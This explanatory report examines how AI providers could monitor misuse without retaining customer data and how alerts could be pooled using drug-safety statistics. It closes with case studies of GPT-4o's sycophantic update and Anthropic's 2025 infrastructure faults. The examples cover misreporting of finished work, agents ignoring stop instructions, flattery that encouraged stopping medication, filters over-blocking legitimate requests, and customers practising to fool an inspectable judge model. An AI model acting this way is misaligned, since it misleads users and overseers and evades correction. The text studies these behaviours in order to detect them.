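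OpenAI can act against a dishonest customer, but none of its staff will have read the evidence. For example, if a company hires a security firm to attack the company's own network, the firm's requests would look like a real attack, and OpenAI would see only something like "cyber, high severity". To keep its account, the firm might have to disclose confidential details of its client's weaknesses.

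It is also unclear how well either system can connect activity at different customers. Both companies want to detect coordination across accounts, but if a thief uses one bank's login on Monday and another bank's on Thursday, the records are in separate stores under separate keys. Neither announcement explains whether the software is allowed to compare those records.

OpenAI's position is also closer to Anthropic's original rule than it appeared in the August dispute. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff can read content that classifiers have flagged.

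Customers have good reason to prefer their own storage. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million bait prompts and found three providers that intruders had breached. Somebody tested stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention is a promise rather than a control, though his employer, GitGuardian, sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts. Moving the logs to the customer leaves less for a thief to find at the provider, but it wouldn't stop a thief who can read prompts while the provider processes them.

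### How far the rollouts have gone

On September 22, OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to its API customers. It has also published the white paper it had promised for that month, and its data guide now refers customers to the paper for details of Private Retention. Customers who want zero data retention with the new system must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

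Anthropic seems to be further behind. In late November it still said Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026", and it was still offering the temporary exception.

Neither company is known to have published how many customers use its system, how many alerts it has raised, or how many of those were false. Anthropic also hasn't published all the rules for human access. Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group for large US banks, said eight of the group's members had worked with Anthropic to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't list those conditions.

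Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. He also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something, so the work of investigating moves to the customer. Both comments appear in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) and apply equally to Anthropic's design.

### Proving what a monitor looks for

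A customer who allows automated monitoring usually can't see what the monitor searches for. A judge model that searches for plans to make biological weapons could search for political opinions if the provider changed a sentence in its prompt. Verifiably scoped monitoring is a proposal to let customers rule this out.

The provider and the customer would first sign a plan that lists the permitted questions and the form of the answers. The provider would encrypt every conversation so that only a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware described earlier, could decrypt it. To run a check, the provider would submit a question along with the encrypted logs. The program inside the environment would refuse any question outside the plan and otherwise release only an answer in the agreed form, which could be as short as one yes or no.

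The logs would still exist, so this is not zero data retention. But the provider could look for patterns across a month of logs without being able to read any conversation, and the customer wouldn't have to store anything.

The proposal also lets a company appeal. Suppose the monitor flags a company for repeatedly discussing a politician, but the name actually belongs to an internal product. The company could submit a second question whose answer would show this, and the sealed program would answer it without revealing the conversations. The designers believe appeals like this could resolve almost any dispute, which seems too optimistic. The security firm's best defence, for example, is a contract with its client, and a program with access only to the logs and the firm's submissions can't easily verify that the contract is genuine.

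The judge has to be an open model so that both sides can inspect it, but this also lets a customer practise tricking a copy. To counter this, the designers suggest choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a hidden filter. The hardware can prove that the agreed check ran, but not that the provider has no second, unencrypted copy of the logs. An outside auditor would have to visit regularly to look for one.

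The designers have built a prototype in which an AI company may ask only what share of a user's chats are about work. It runs the procedure from start to finish, but it is not yet safe for real conversations because anyone can sign in as either party and see that party's data.

### Pooling the alerts

An alert that contains only a category and a severity is much easier to share than a conversation. Several providers could add up their weekly alerts about cyberattacks without sharing any customer's text. They could also calculate alert rates, because a provider can still count requests under zero data retention. OpenAI, for example, treats usage statistics as its own system data rather than customer content.

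A provider that doesn't keep the traffic can't read flagged conversations, which is the best way to catch a judge's false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's system raises 200 alerts in a month and only ten concern real misuse. OpenAI would contribute all 200 to the pool. If Anthropic's system performed identically but sent its alerts only to customers, Anthropic would contribute none. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that OpenAI had a serious problem and Anthropic had none, although the misuse was the same.

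Customers could fix much of this by reporting whether they confirmed or dismissed each alert. They would need some protection, since a company that confirms misuse by its own staff might lose access to the model. An independent reviewer could check a small sample of the dismissed alerts, under the customer's confidentiality rules.

The providers would also have to agree on what an alert means. No common format is known, and one company's "high severity" might be another's "medium". A useful format would include the definition of the category, the number of requests checked, how the system selected them, and the customer's verdict. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, has invited others to help set standards for this kind of monitoring, so there may still be time to agree on a common format before each company settles on its own.

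Even a perfect format would serve only part of the purpose of shared telemetry. Both systems are mainly designed to detect serious misuse, although OpenAI also mentions agents that ignore an instruction to stop. If a model told a bank that it had checked 60 invoices when it had skipped 11 of them, neither system would be likely to raise an alert. The bank could find such failures by running a judge on its own logs, then contribute the count to a pool. The provider could supply the judge and its prompt so that customers' counts were comparable.

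### Open-weight models on private machines

Both companies' systems work only because customers' requests pass through servers that run the provider's software. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer cannot check the requests, has no account to suspend, and may not know how many people use the model.

Some of this use could still become visible. When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model for customers, it can monitor the traffic much as it does for other models. A hospital that runs one on its own servers can log everything and share failure counts if it wants to. But contributors would be people who take safety seriously, while someone using the model to write malware can leave the monitoring out or delete it.

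Pooled data from such volunteers might therefore give a reasonable picture of a model's accidental failures in careful organisations, but be nearly useless for studying its misuse. Researchers can also estimate accidental failures without volunteers, by running the model on public conversations such as WildChat. For misuse, they mostly have to rely on evidence from victims, such as malware found on their machines, and this evidence often doesn't show which model was used.

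This blind spot also makes data from providers that do monitor harder to interpret. If stricter checks drive attackers from commercial models to private ones, alerts at every participating company could fall while the number of attacks stays the same.

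## Finding a signal in pooled data: the methods of drug safety

Anyone who receives pooled alerts or failure counts has to decide which ones to investigate. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. Clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so after approving a drug, regulators keep looking for signals, which are patterns in the data that suggest a new problem without proving it. They collect reports from people who suspect that a drug harmed someone, and search the health records of millions of patients.

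### Comparing complaints

The database of the FDA, the US drug regulator, held 32.8 million reports in March 2026, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026). About 2 million more arrive each year. Drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, combines reports from more than 100 countries.

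These databases don't record how many people took a drug without harm. Humira, an arthritis drug, has 662,612 reports in the FDA's database, and the diabetes drug metformin has 289,723. The higher count doesn't show that Humira is more dangerous, because the totals also depend on how many people take each drug, how long it has been on sale and how readily its users report problems.

Regulators therefore look at what share of a drug's reports concern a particular reaction. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, divided this share by the same share for other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, and searching for unusually high ratios is called disproportionality analysis. Here is the calculation for an invented collection of reports about AI models:

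| | Reports of false claims of finished work | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Other models | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 6

The usual rule flags a drug-reaction pair for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20. Model A's value is above 70. Even three reports out of 100 would give the same ratio and pass all three tests, so the rule flags a wide range of pairs.

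In British data from 1996 to 1998, Evans and colleagues found 481 pairs that passed. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The other 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

The disease problem also affects reports about AI models. If lonely people favour a certain companion chatbot, reports about it will mention distress unusually often, even if its replies are good. Drug researchers can reduce this bias by comparing a drug only with its alternatives, as *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* did for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. Analysts of pooled AI data could similarly compare companion chatbots only with one another.

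### Why a ratio of 6 is not a sixfold risk

EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, calls a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting", because the ratio describes reports, not risk. Suppose model A and the other models each handled 10 million jobs, and users reported three false claims per million jobs for model A and five per million for the others. Model A had the lower rate, but its ratio is 6 because its users complained far less about everything else. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) compare the ratio to an old statistic on causes of death, which has the same flaw. A group can have a high share of deaths from cancer because few of its members die of anything else.

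The ratio can also hide a problem. If another 4,000 people complain about model A's tone, false claims make up only 30 out of 5,000 reports and the ratio drops to 1.2. If every model makes false claims equally often, the ratio is about 1, even when false claims are common. This second case is a serious limitation for an AI pool, because companies that use similar training methods may well produce models with the same faults. Only a count of failures per job would reveal those shared faults.

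Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. If the same share of model A's failures went unreported, its 30 reports would represent about 500 failures. But the rate ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, which would put the number of failures between about 170 and 1,500.

Under-reporting does not always distort the ratio. If model A's users report only half as many problems of every kind, false claims are still 3% of their reports. But the ratio is distorted when people report one failure of one model unusually often. For example, users can catch false claims more easily if a model shows its work, so a more transparent model would attract more reports of false claims and appear less honest.

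Publicity has a similar effect. If a newspaper story about model A's false claims doubles the number of reports about them, those reports become 60 out of 1,030 and the ratio rises to nearly 12, although the model hasn't changed. Lakhan lists media attention, regulators' warnings and lawsuits as possible causes of extra reports. Zantac, a heartburn drug that became the subject of mass litigation, has more reports than metformin, one of the world's most widely used drugs.

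Duplicates can also create a false signal, since a patient, a doctor and a drug company may all report the same event. VigiBase uses a method called vigiMatch to find them, according to *Active surveillance for the safety and effectiveness of health products for COVID-19*. If 20 of model A's 30 reports described the same viral conversation, removing the 19 duplicates would leave 11 reports among 981, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 2.2. Analysts would find such duplicates harder to notice if the pool hid the conversations from them.

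### What voluntary reports could add for AI

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples online, including some in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the outcome was partly luck, because the fault affected many kinds of users and produced funny or shocking posts. Reddit accounts of people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT drew no comparable response from OpenAI.

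As a remedy, they propose a permanent system in which people report problems with a particular AI product and an administrator looks for patterns. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, which are of little use for learning how one model behaves.

The administrator would have to analyse the reports together as well as respond to each one. The US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank and requires a reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. Vaccine regulators do search for patterns. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, analysis of the vaccine reports helped show that the added risk was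 concentrated in younger men. An AI fault could likewise be confined to one language or one kind of job.

People can also report problems that nobody thought to ask the judge models described earlier to check for. But some users provoke bad behaviour on purpose, as many did with the flattering version of ChatGPT. Their reports can reveal a real weakness, but they don't show how often it affects other users.

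### Searching health records where they are kept

A 2007 law required the FDA to look for risks actively and not just wait for reports. The agency built Sentinel, a network of insurers and other organisations that hold health data. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how it answers a question:

1. Each organisation, called a data partner, converts its records into a shared format, the common data model. A prescription or diagnosis then looks the same in every partner's data.
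2. The FDA turns its question into a program. The program might count people who start a certain drug and later go to hospital with a heart attack.
3. The Sentinel Operations Center sends the program to the partners, who run it on their own computers.
4. The partners send back summary results, and the center combines them.

The patients' records stay with the partners. Unlike in secure aggregation, the center sees each partner's results separately. This gives the partners less secrecy, but the center can notice when one of them returns implausible numbers.

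In April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing. It also had 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States, so it must count many people more than once, for example after they change insurers. Pooled data from AI companies would also double-count anyone who uses models from several companies.

The common data model would be the hardest part for AI companies to copy. American insurers already record treatments and diagnoses in standard codes, which they need to pay bills. AI companies have no standard code for a model's false claim that it finished its work. A query to them would therefore have to include a judge model and its prompt, much as outside researchers supplied the questions in Anthropic's 2026 pilot.

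### Repeated tests and false alarms

Sentinel can repeat an analysis whenever new data arrive, which is called sequential surveillance. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and analysts repeat it ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

One solution is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. At each check, analysts compare the number of events so far, c, with the number they would expect if there were no added risk, E. If c is larger than E, they calculate

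c × ln(c / E) − (c − E)

They raise an alarm only if the result reaches a limit, which they set so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%. If they plan to stop once the expected number reaches ten, the limit is 3.47.

Suppose the analysts running an AI pool expect five false claims by March and find ten. This would be significant on an ordinary test, because chance alone would produce ten or more only 3% of the time. But the formula gives only 1.9, so the analysts would keep monitoring. They would raise an alarm at 12 false claims, where the formula gives 3.51.

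*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried this test on past data from nine American health plans. The test raised alarms for four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and none for the two drug-outcome pairs that served as harmless controls. Two controls are too few to establish how often false alarms occur. The known harms may also have been unusually easy to find. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that doctors record established side effects differently from new ones, so success in detecting established ones may not carry over to new ones.

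The test also controls false alarms for only one question at a time. A pool that tracked 19 kinds of failure at five companies would require 95 such tests, which would produce about five false alarms on average even if nothing had changed.

Sentinel uses a different method, TreeScan, to search for side effects nobody has suggested. It arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups such as heart disease down to specific conditions, and checks each branch for more diagnoses than expected, adjusting for the number of branches checked. The FDA has used it on eight products. In the first three, it mostly found known side effects or conditions that the patients were likely to have anyway. Two analyses produced alerts that led to formal investigations, both of which the FDA closed early.

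So far, Sentinel's open-ended search has not led to a confirmed new danger. The system has been more useful for testing suspicions raised elsewhere. This supports the earlier suggestion that an AI pool use its counts to measure failures rather than to discover them.

### Sentinel's results and its future

Sentinel had completed 784 analyses since 2016, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of talks with drug companies about Sentinel's funding. The analyses contributed to 12 changes in drug labels and one withdrawal, among other decisions. Many were reassuring, including 17 studies between 2022 and 2024 in which the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act.

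It is less clear that drug safety problems now come to light faster. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports on a review of 560 drugs. Overall, the time to a drug's first safety action did not change after the 2007 law, though some actions came earlier. The law did many things, so this before-and-after comparison is only indirect evidence about Sentinel.

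Sentinel also can't answer many of the questions the FDA has for it. Between 2016 and 2021 the agency judged it insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 60%, according to a presentation from the Sentinel System (2024). The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons for more recent cases, excluding some questions about pregnancy. One concern can have several reasons. The main ones have close equivalents in AI:

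| Why Sentinel could not answer | Safety concerns, 2022–2024 | Possible equivalent in an AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Too little clinical detail, such as test results | 60 | Counts without a record of what the agent did |
| Codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 | No category that fits the failure |
| Nobody had validated a way to identify the condition | 25 | A judge model with unknown error rates |
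| Patients were not in the data for long enough | 25 | Logs deleted after 30 days |
| The study needed another organisation's data | 21 | Only the deployer knows what happened afterwards |
| Too few patients | 3 | Too few conversations |

Only three concerns involved too few patients. Size still matters, since Sentinel had avoided that problem by recruiting large insurers. But the finding suggests that companies could pool a huge number of conversations and still be unable to answer most safety questions if they didn't record the right details.

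The FDA has tried to fill the gaps by linking insurance claims to medical records. The linked network covers more than 25 million people, about a fifth as many as the main one, so the agency gets more detail about fewer people. The operators of an AI pool might do the same, counting common categories everywhere and studying a smaller set of conversations closely.

Sentinel is expensive. Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel To Begin Expansion This Fall* reported plans for contracts of up to $220 million to develop three centers. In March 2026 the FDA awarded a temporary $31.7 million contract to Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, the insurer whose team runs the system (BidPulsar, 2026). The contract was meant to keep the legally required service running without a gap, according to Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026).

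The FDA plans to replace the distributed design. In November 2025 it told drug companies that Sentinel 3.0 would keep the data on one central platform and that its goals included efficiency and flexibility, FDA minutes show. In December it proposed that its own staff, not contractors, run the analyses. The FDA and the companies had not agreed on funding when they met on December 17, according to the minutes. Under notices from March 2026, a contractor would license the data and a government platform would store them, according to HigherGov (2026).

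Sentinel is therefore a weaker argument for distributed queries than it was a few years ago. It has shown that they can work on a national scale for years, but the agency with the most experience of them now prefers data in one place. AI companies are unlikely to centralize their data, because they have promised many customers that nobody will see their conversations, whereas data brokers already sell access to health records.

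### Would pooled records have caught Vioxx?

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 and withdrew it on September 30, 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then tens of millions of people had taken it. The case helped persuade Congress to pass the 2007 law, and it is a good test of what pooled data can do.

The first warnings about Vioxx came from Merck's own trials. David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, told the Senate that a study before approval had found nearly seven times as many heart attacks with low-dose Vioxx. In November 2000, a trial called VIGOR reported five times the risk with high-dose Vioxx as with the painkiller naproxen. Merck replied that naproxen protected the heart and Vioxx was safe. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004) cites two studies from 2002 against this claim.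 One found a doubled risk with high-dose Vioxx, and the other found no effect from naproxen. Berman (2021) uses Merck's internal emails to trace what its scientists knew about the risk in 2000 and 2001.

The 2007 study of nine health plans included Vioxx. If monitoring had begun at the drug's launch in May 1999 and taken the 13 to 39 months that the study found, it would have raised the alarm between June 2000 and August 2002. That is two to four years before the withdrawal, but between five months before and 21 months after VIGOR's publication. A network with ten times as many patients could in principle have collected the same number of heart attacks in a tenth of the time, although insurance records take a while to arrive.

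Pooled records might have been most valuable for settling the argument about naproxen. VIGOR compared Vioxx only with naproxen, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen protective. Health records also include people who took neither drug and people who took Vioxx at lower doses. Graham's team studied such records at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, and found that Vioxx carried 3.7 times the risk of the rival drug Celebrex at high doses and 1.5 times at low doses. But the work took nearly three years and wasn't finished until August 2004.

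Even an early answer might not have led to action. About 18 months after VIGOR, the FDA added the heart attack risk to the drug's label, but not under "Warnings". Graham says prescriptions for the high dose didn't fall. He also says managers pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that one dismissed his study as "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal. He thinks the officials who had approved the drug were reluctant to admit a mistake.

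Graham was a party to this dispute, and some of his numbers are uncertain. The estimate from his study was nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, while applying the risks from Merck's trials gave 88,000 to 139,000. But the timeline supports his main point that the FDA had serious evidence years before the drug left the market. OpenAI was similarly slow to act on early evidence of the Hugging Face breach, so faster detection would not have been enough in either case.

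### From a signal to a decision

A more successful case began with a single published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers. The table shows how the FDA responded and how a pool might handle the invented signal about model A.

| Step | Beta-blockers | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | FDA staff found the report in a medical journal | The reporting ratio reached 6 |
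| Validation | Staff judged that the risk deserved a full evaluation | Analysts remove duplicates, read the reports and try to reproduce the failure |
| Assessment | Sentinel measured how many children took the drugs and how often their blood sugar fell too low; the FDA also used other reports and poison-center data | Companies run the same judge on their own logs and compare failures per job |
| Action | The FDA approved new warnings for the whole group of drugs | The provider fixes the model, restores the old version or warns deployers |

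Assessment could easily overturn the signal about model A. If the companies found 40 false claims per 100,000 jobs for model A and 38 for the others, the ratio of 6 would mostly reflect what users had chosen to report. If they found 40 for model A and 8 for the others, model A would have a real problem, though the companies would still need to check that the models did similar work, because false claims may be more common in long coding jobs than in short chats.

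A company has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. AI companies have less reason to wait, because some of their remedies cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A provider could restore an older version of a model for a week while it investigated. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had built into their software would require much stronger evidence.

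The FDA publishes potential signals every quarter and says the law also requires it to publish its criteria for doing so. An AI pool could warn deployers in the same way, before anyone had established the cause. But publicity attracts reports, so after an announcement the pool would have to ignore the reporting ratio for a while and rely on failures counted in logs.

Good data can also justify removing a safeguard. Doctors who prescribed the schizophrenia drug clozapine had to document regular blood tests, because the drug can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Sentinel's figures on how people used clozapine and how often the shortage occurred helped the FDA decide to end the requirement in 2025. Pooled data might similarly show that an AI filter blocks thousands of legitimate requests and prevents almost no harm.

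### How far the comparison goes

Drug safety is a good example for AI to follow in some respects. Both industries release products to huge numbers of people after tests that can't reveal every rare harm. Drug trials exclude many kinds of patients, and AI tests leave out many of the ways people use a model. In both cases, even a small added risk can affect thousands of people.

An alarm that takes 13 months is useful for a drug that stays on the market for decades, but AI changes much faster. Claude Fable 5 had two successors within six months of its release. High traffic partly makes up for this. If a failure normally occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 500,000 conversations should contain about five cases, and a large provider may collect that many conversations in less than a day. Detection could therefore be quick enough, but an assessment that took three years, like Graham's, would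 be about a model that nobody used any more.

A prescription records the drug, the dose and the date. An AI user's exposure is harder to describe, because the same model may have different instructions, tools and filters in every product, and a company can change any of them without renaming the model. The length of an agent's run also matters, just as dose did with Vioxx, which was more dangerous at high doses. A pool would have to record at least the model version, the product, the tools and the length of the run.

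Drug safety researchers have to work out whether a pill caused a heart attack when the two appear in separate records. A chatbot transcript often contains the request, the failure and the evidence together. Analysts can replay it many times, or change one sentence and see whether the failure disappears, which nobody can do with a patient. But sharing the evidence also means sharing a private conversation, and sometimes a working method for misuse. The transcript may also be misleading. If an agent falsely reports that it has checked 60 invoices, the harm may appear only in the customer's books.

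The biggest difference between drug safety and AI is who holds the data. Sentinel's records come mainly from insurers, which don't make the drugs and can compare people who take a drug with people who don't. An AI provider holds most of the evidence about its own product and sees only its own users. Cloud companies and large deployers that use several providers' models are closer to insurers, so they could be useful data partners. Drug companies must also file reports with the FDA by law, and the FDA can order a manufacturer to carry out a study when those reports and Sentinel can't resolve a serious concern. No regulator has comparable power over the everyday records of AI companies.

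## Telling a change in the model from a change in its use

An AI company's failure rate can nearly double without any change in its model. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of chats and 1% of agent tasks, and agent tasks make up 10% of its traffic. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

If agent tasks grow to 30% of traffic, the overall rate becomes

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%

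The model is as reliable as before at both kinds of work, but an analyst who saw only the overall rates might well blame the latest release.

### Correcting for a change in use

To correct for this, the analyst calculates what the rate would have been if the mix of uses had stayed the same. The analyst measures the failure rate for each kind of use, then weights the new rates by the old shares, 90% and 10%. In the example, this gives 0.19% both times. The correction can also reverse the apparent direction of a change. If an update cut agent failures from 1% to 0.6% while agent tasks grew to 30% of traffic, the raw rate would still rise from 0.19% to 0.25%, but the corrected rate would fall to 0.15%.

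Reweighting only corrects for differences that the categories capture. If the typical agent task grows from ten minutes to three hours, agents will probably fail more often, and the model will look worse even after the correction. The company could split agent tasks by length, but each group would then contain fewer failures. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, had this problem when they tracked the health of newborn babies at an English hospital. They warn that smaller groups make small changes harder to detect, and that watching more groups produces more false alarms.

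New kinds of use are a harder problem. Suppose the company launches a browsing agent in March that fails in 5% of tasks. The agent wasn't part of February's mix, so a rate based on that mix leaves out its failures. The company has to report them separately until it has enough data to adopt a new fixed mix. Replaying old WildChat conversations through each new model keeps the use constant, but it also leaves out new kinds of use.

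A company can track the mix of requests it receives without anyone reading conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that checks for shifts in structured descriptions of users' requests rather than the text itself. The system runs in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Companies could pool such descriptions more easily than conversations if they agreed on how to describe a request.

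### An alarm with a running total

A small but lasting rise is easy to miss in daily figures, because each day's count could be chance. The cumulative sum chart, which dates from 1954, adds up the small excesses until chance is an unlikely explanation. For daily counts, *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the formula

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + Y_t − k), where k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

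Y_t is the number of failures on day t, λ₀ is the usual daily number, and λ₁ is the higher number the company wants to catch. The total, C, starts at zero, and the company investigates when C passes a chosen limit.

If a company usually has 10 failures a day and wants to catch a rise to 15, k is about 12.3. Here is a week with a limit of 11:

| Day | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
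| 2 | 13 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 15 | 12.8 (alarm) |

No single day's count is remarkable, since even the highest, 17, would be matched or exceeded by chance about one day in 37. Four high days in a row are much less likely. Because the total never falls below zero, a good month can't hide a bad week that follows it. It could in the repeated tests used with Sentinel, because those count everything since monitoring began.

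The company also has to allow for changes in use. When the aim is to catch a 50% rise, k is always 1.23 times the expected count. If extra agent tasks raise the expected count from 10 to 20, k should therefore rise from 12.3 to 24.7. Imperial College London runs alarms for English hospitals on the same principle. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the college compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for such a patient, then applies a cumulative sum chart to the differences.

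A new model has little history from which to estimate the usual number of failures per day. Ten days at 10 failures a day give about 100 failures, and chance could easily make the estimate 10% too low. By a rough calculation, the chart would then raise false alarms about five times as often as it would with a correct estimate.

The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops, so interactions depend on one another. One person who retries a failing task 20 times could set off the alarm in the example. Counting each user once a day would prevent that.

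### Watching hundreds of categories at once

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Sibanda and Sibanda wanted to catch a 50% rise in the odds that a baby would score poorly on a health check just after birth. For first-time mothers, a limit of 1 gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and caught a real rise after 710. A limit of 1.5 gave a false alarm every 4,420 births but took 1,300 to catch the rise.

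In the AI example, a chart with a limit of 11 gives roughly one false alarm a year and detects a rise to 15 after about five days. With 300 such charts, a company would have a false alarm nearly every day. Reducing that to one a year in total would require a limit of about 25, raising the average delay to about ten days. The added delay is modest because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

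Increases in rare failures are much harder to detect. If a failure usually occurs once every ten days instead of ten times a day, detecting a 50% rise takes about a hundred times as long, or nearly three years with the stricter limit. Five companies of similar size could cut this to about seven months by pooling their counts, provided that the failure became more common at all of them.

Pooling slows detection when a change affects only one company. Suppose five companies each have 10 failures a day, and one company's failures rise to 15. The total rises only from 50 to 55, and a chart of the total would take more than four times as long to show the change as the company's own chart. A pool should therefore chart each company's failures as well as the total.

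Analysts can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) warns that a method that works well on one data series may not work when analysts run it unaltered on many. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), strict control of the false discovery rate can also make the threshold rise over time, so a change that comes late may take very long to detect.

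The English hospital alarms are a real-world test of monitoring on this scale. They cover 122 kinds of diagnosis and surgery, each charted separately at every general hospital group, and each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. With about 135 hospital groups, chance alone would produce around 16 alerts a year. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year, so most of them probably had a cause other than chance.

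Many of those causes were not bad care. Cecil and colleagues examined 154 alerts that the regulator had pursued. In half the cases, hospitals found problems with how staff had coded the records. They found care that could be improved in 69%, but thought poor care might have affected patients in only 25%. The 69% is hard to interpret, because reviewers might also have found something to improve at hospitals without an alert. The AI equivalent of a coding problem is a judge model that starts to label conversations differently, so analysts should check the judge before they conclude that the deployed model has changed.

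### The flattering update of April 2025

The flattering ChatGPT update mentioned earlier was a new version of GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Its results on the company's standard tests were generally good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The problem was clear by Sunday, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

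Failure rates from other companies would have added little, because OpenAI knew when it had changed the model and had conversations from before and after the change. It lacked a measure of sycophancy, so a shared list of failures to test for might have been more useful. Researchers had already reported in 2023 that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, and OpenAI suspects that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem.

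In a pool that used customer satisfaction as its measure, the update could even have looked like an improvement. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that might distort their beliefs, values or actions.

A change in use made the fault more serious. OpenAI says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font. Pooled data on conversation topics might have drawn attention to this shift, though OpenAI had enough traffic to detect it from its own data.

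### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
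- From August 25, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into code.
- An update in late August exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes made Claude choose the wrong next word.

Between September 2 and 16, Anthropic fixed or reversed most of the changes. Its tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company knew complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

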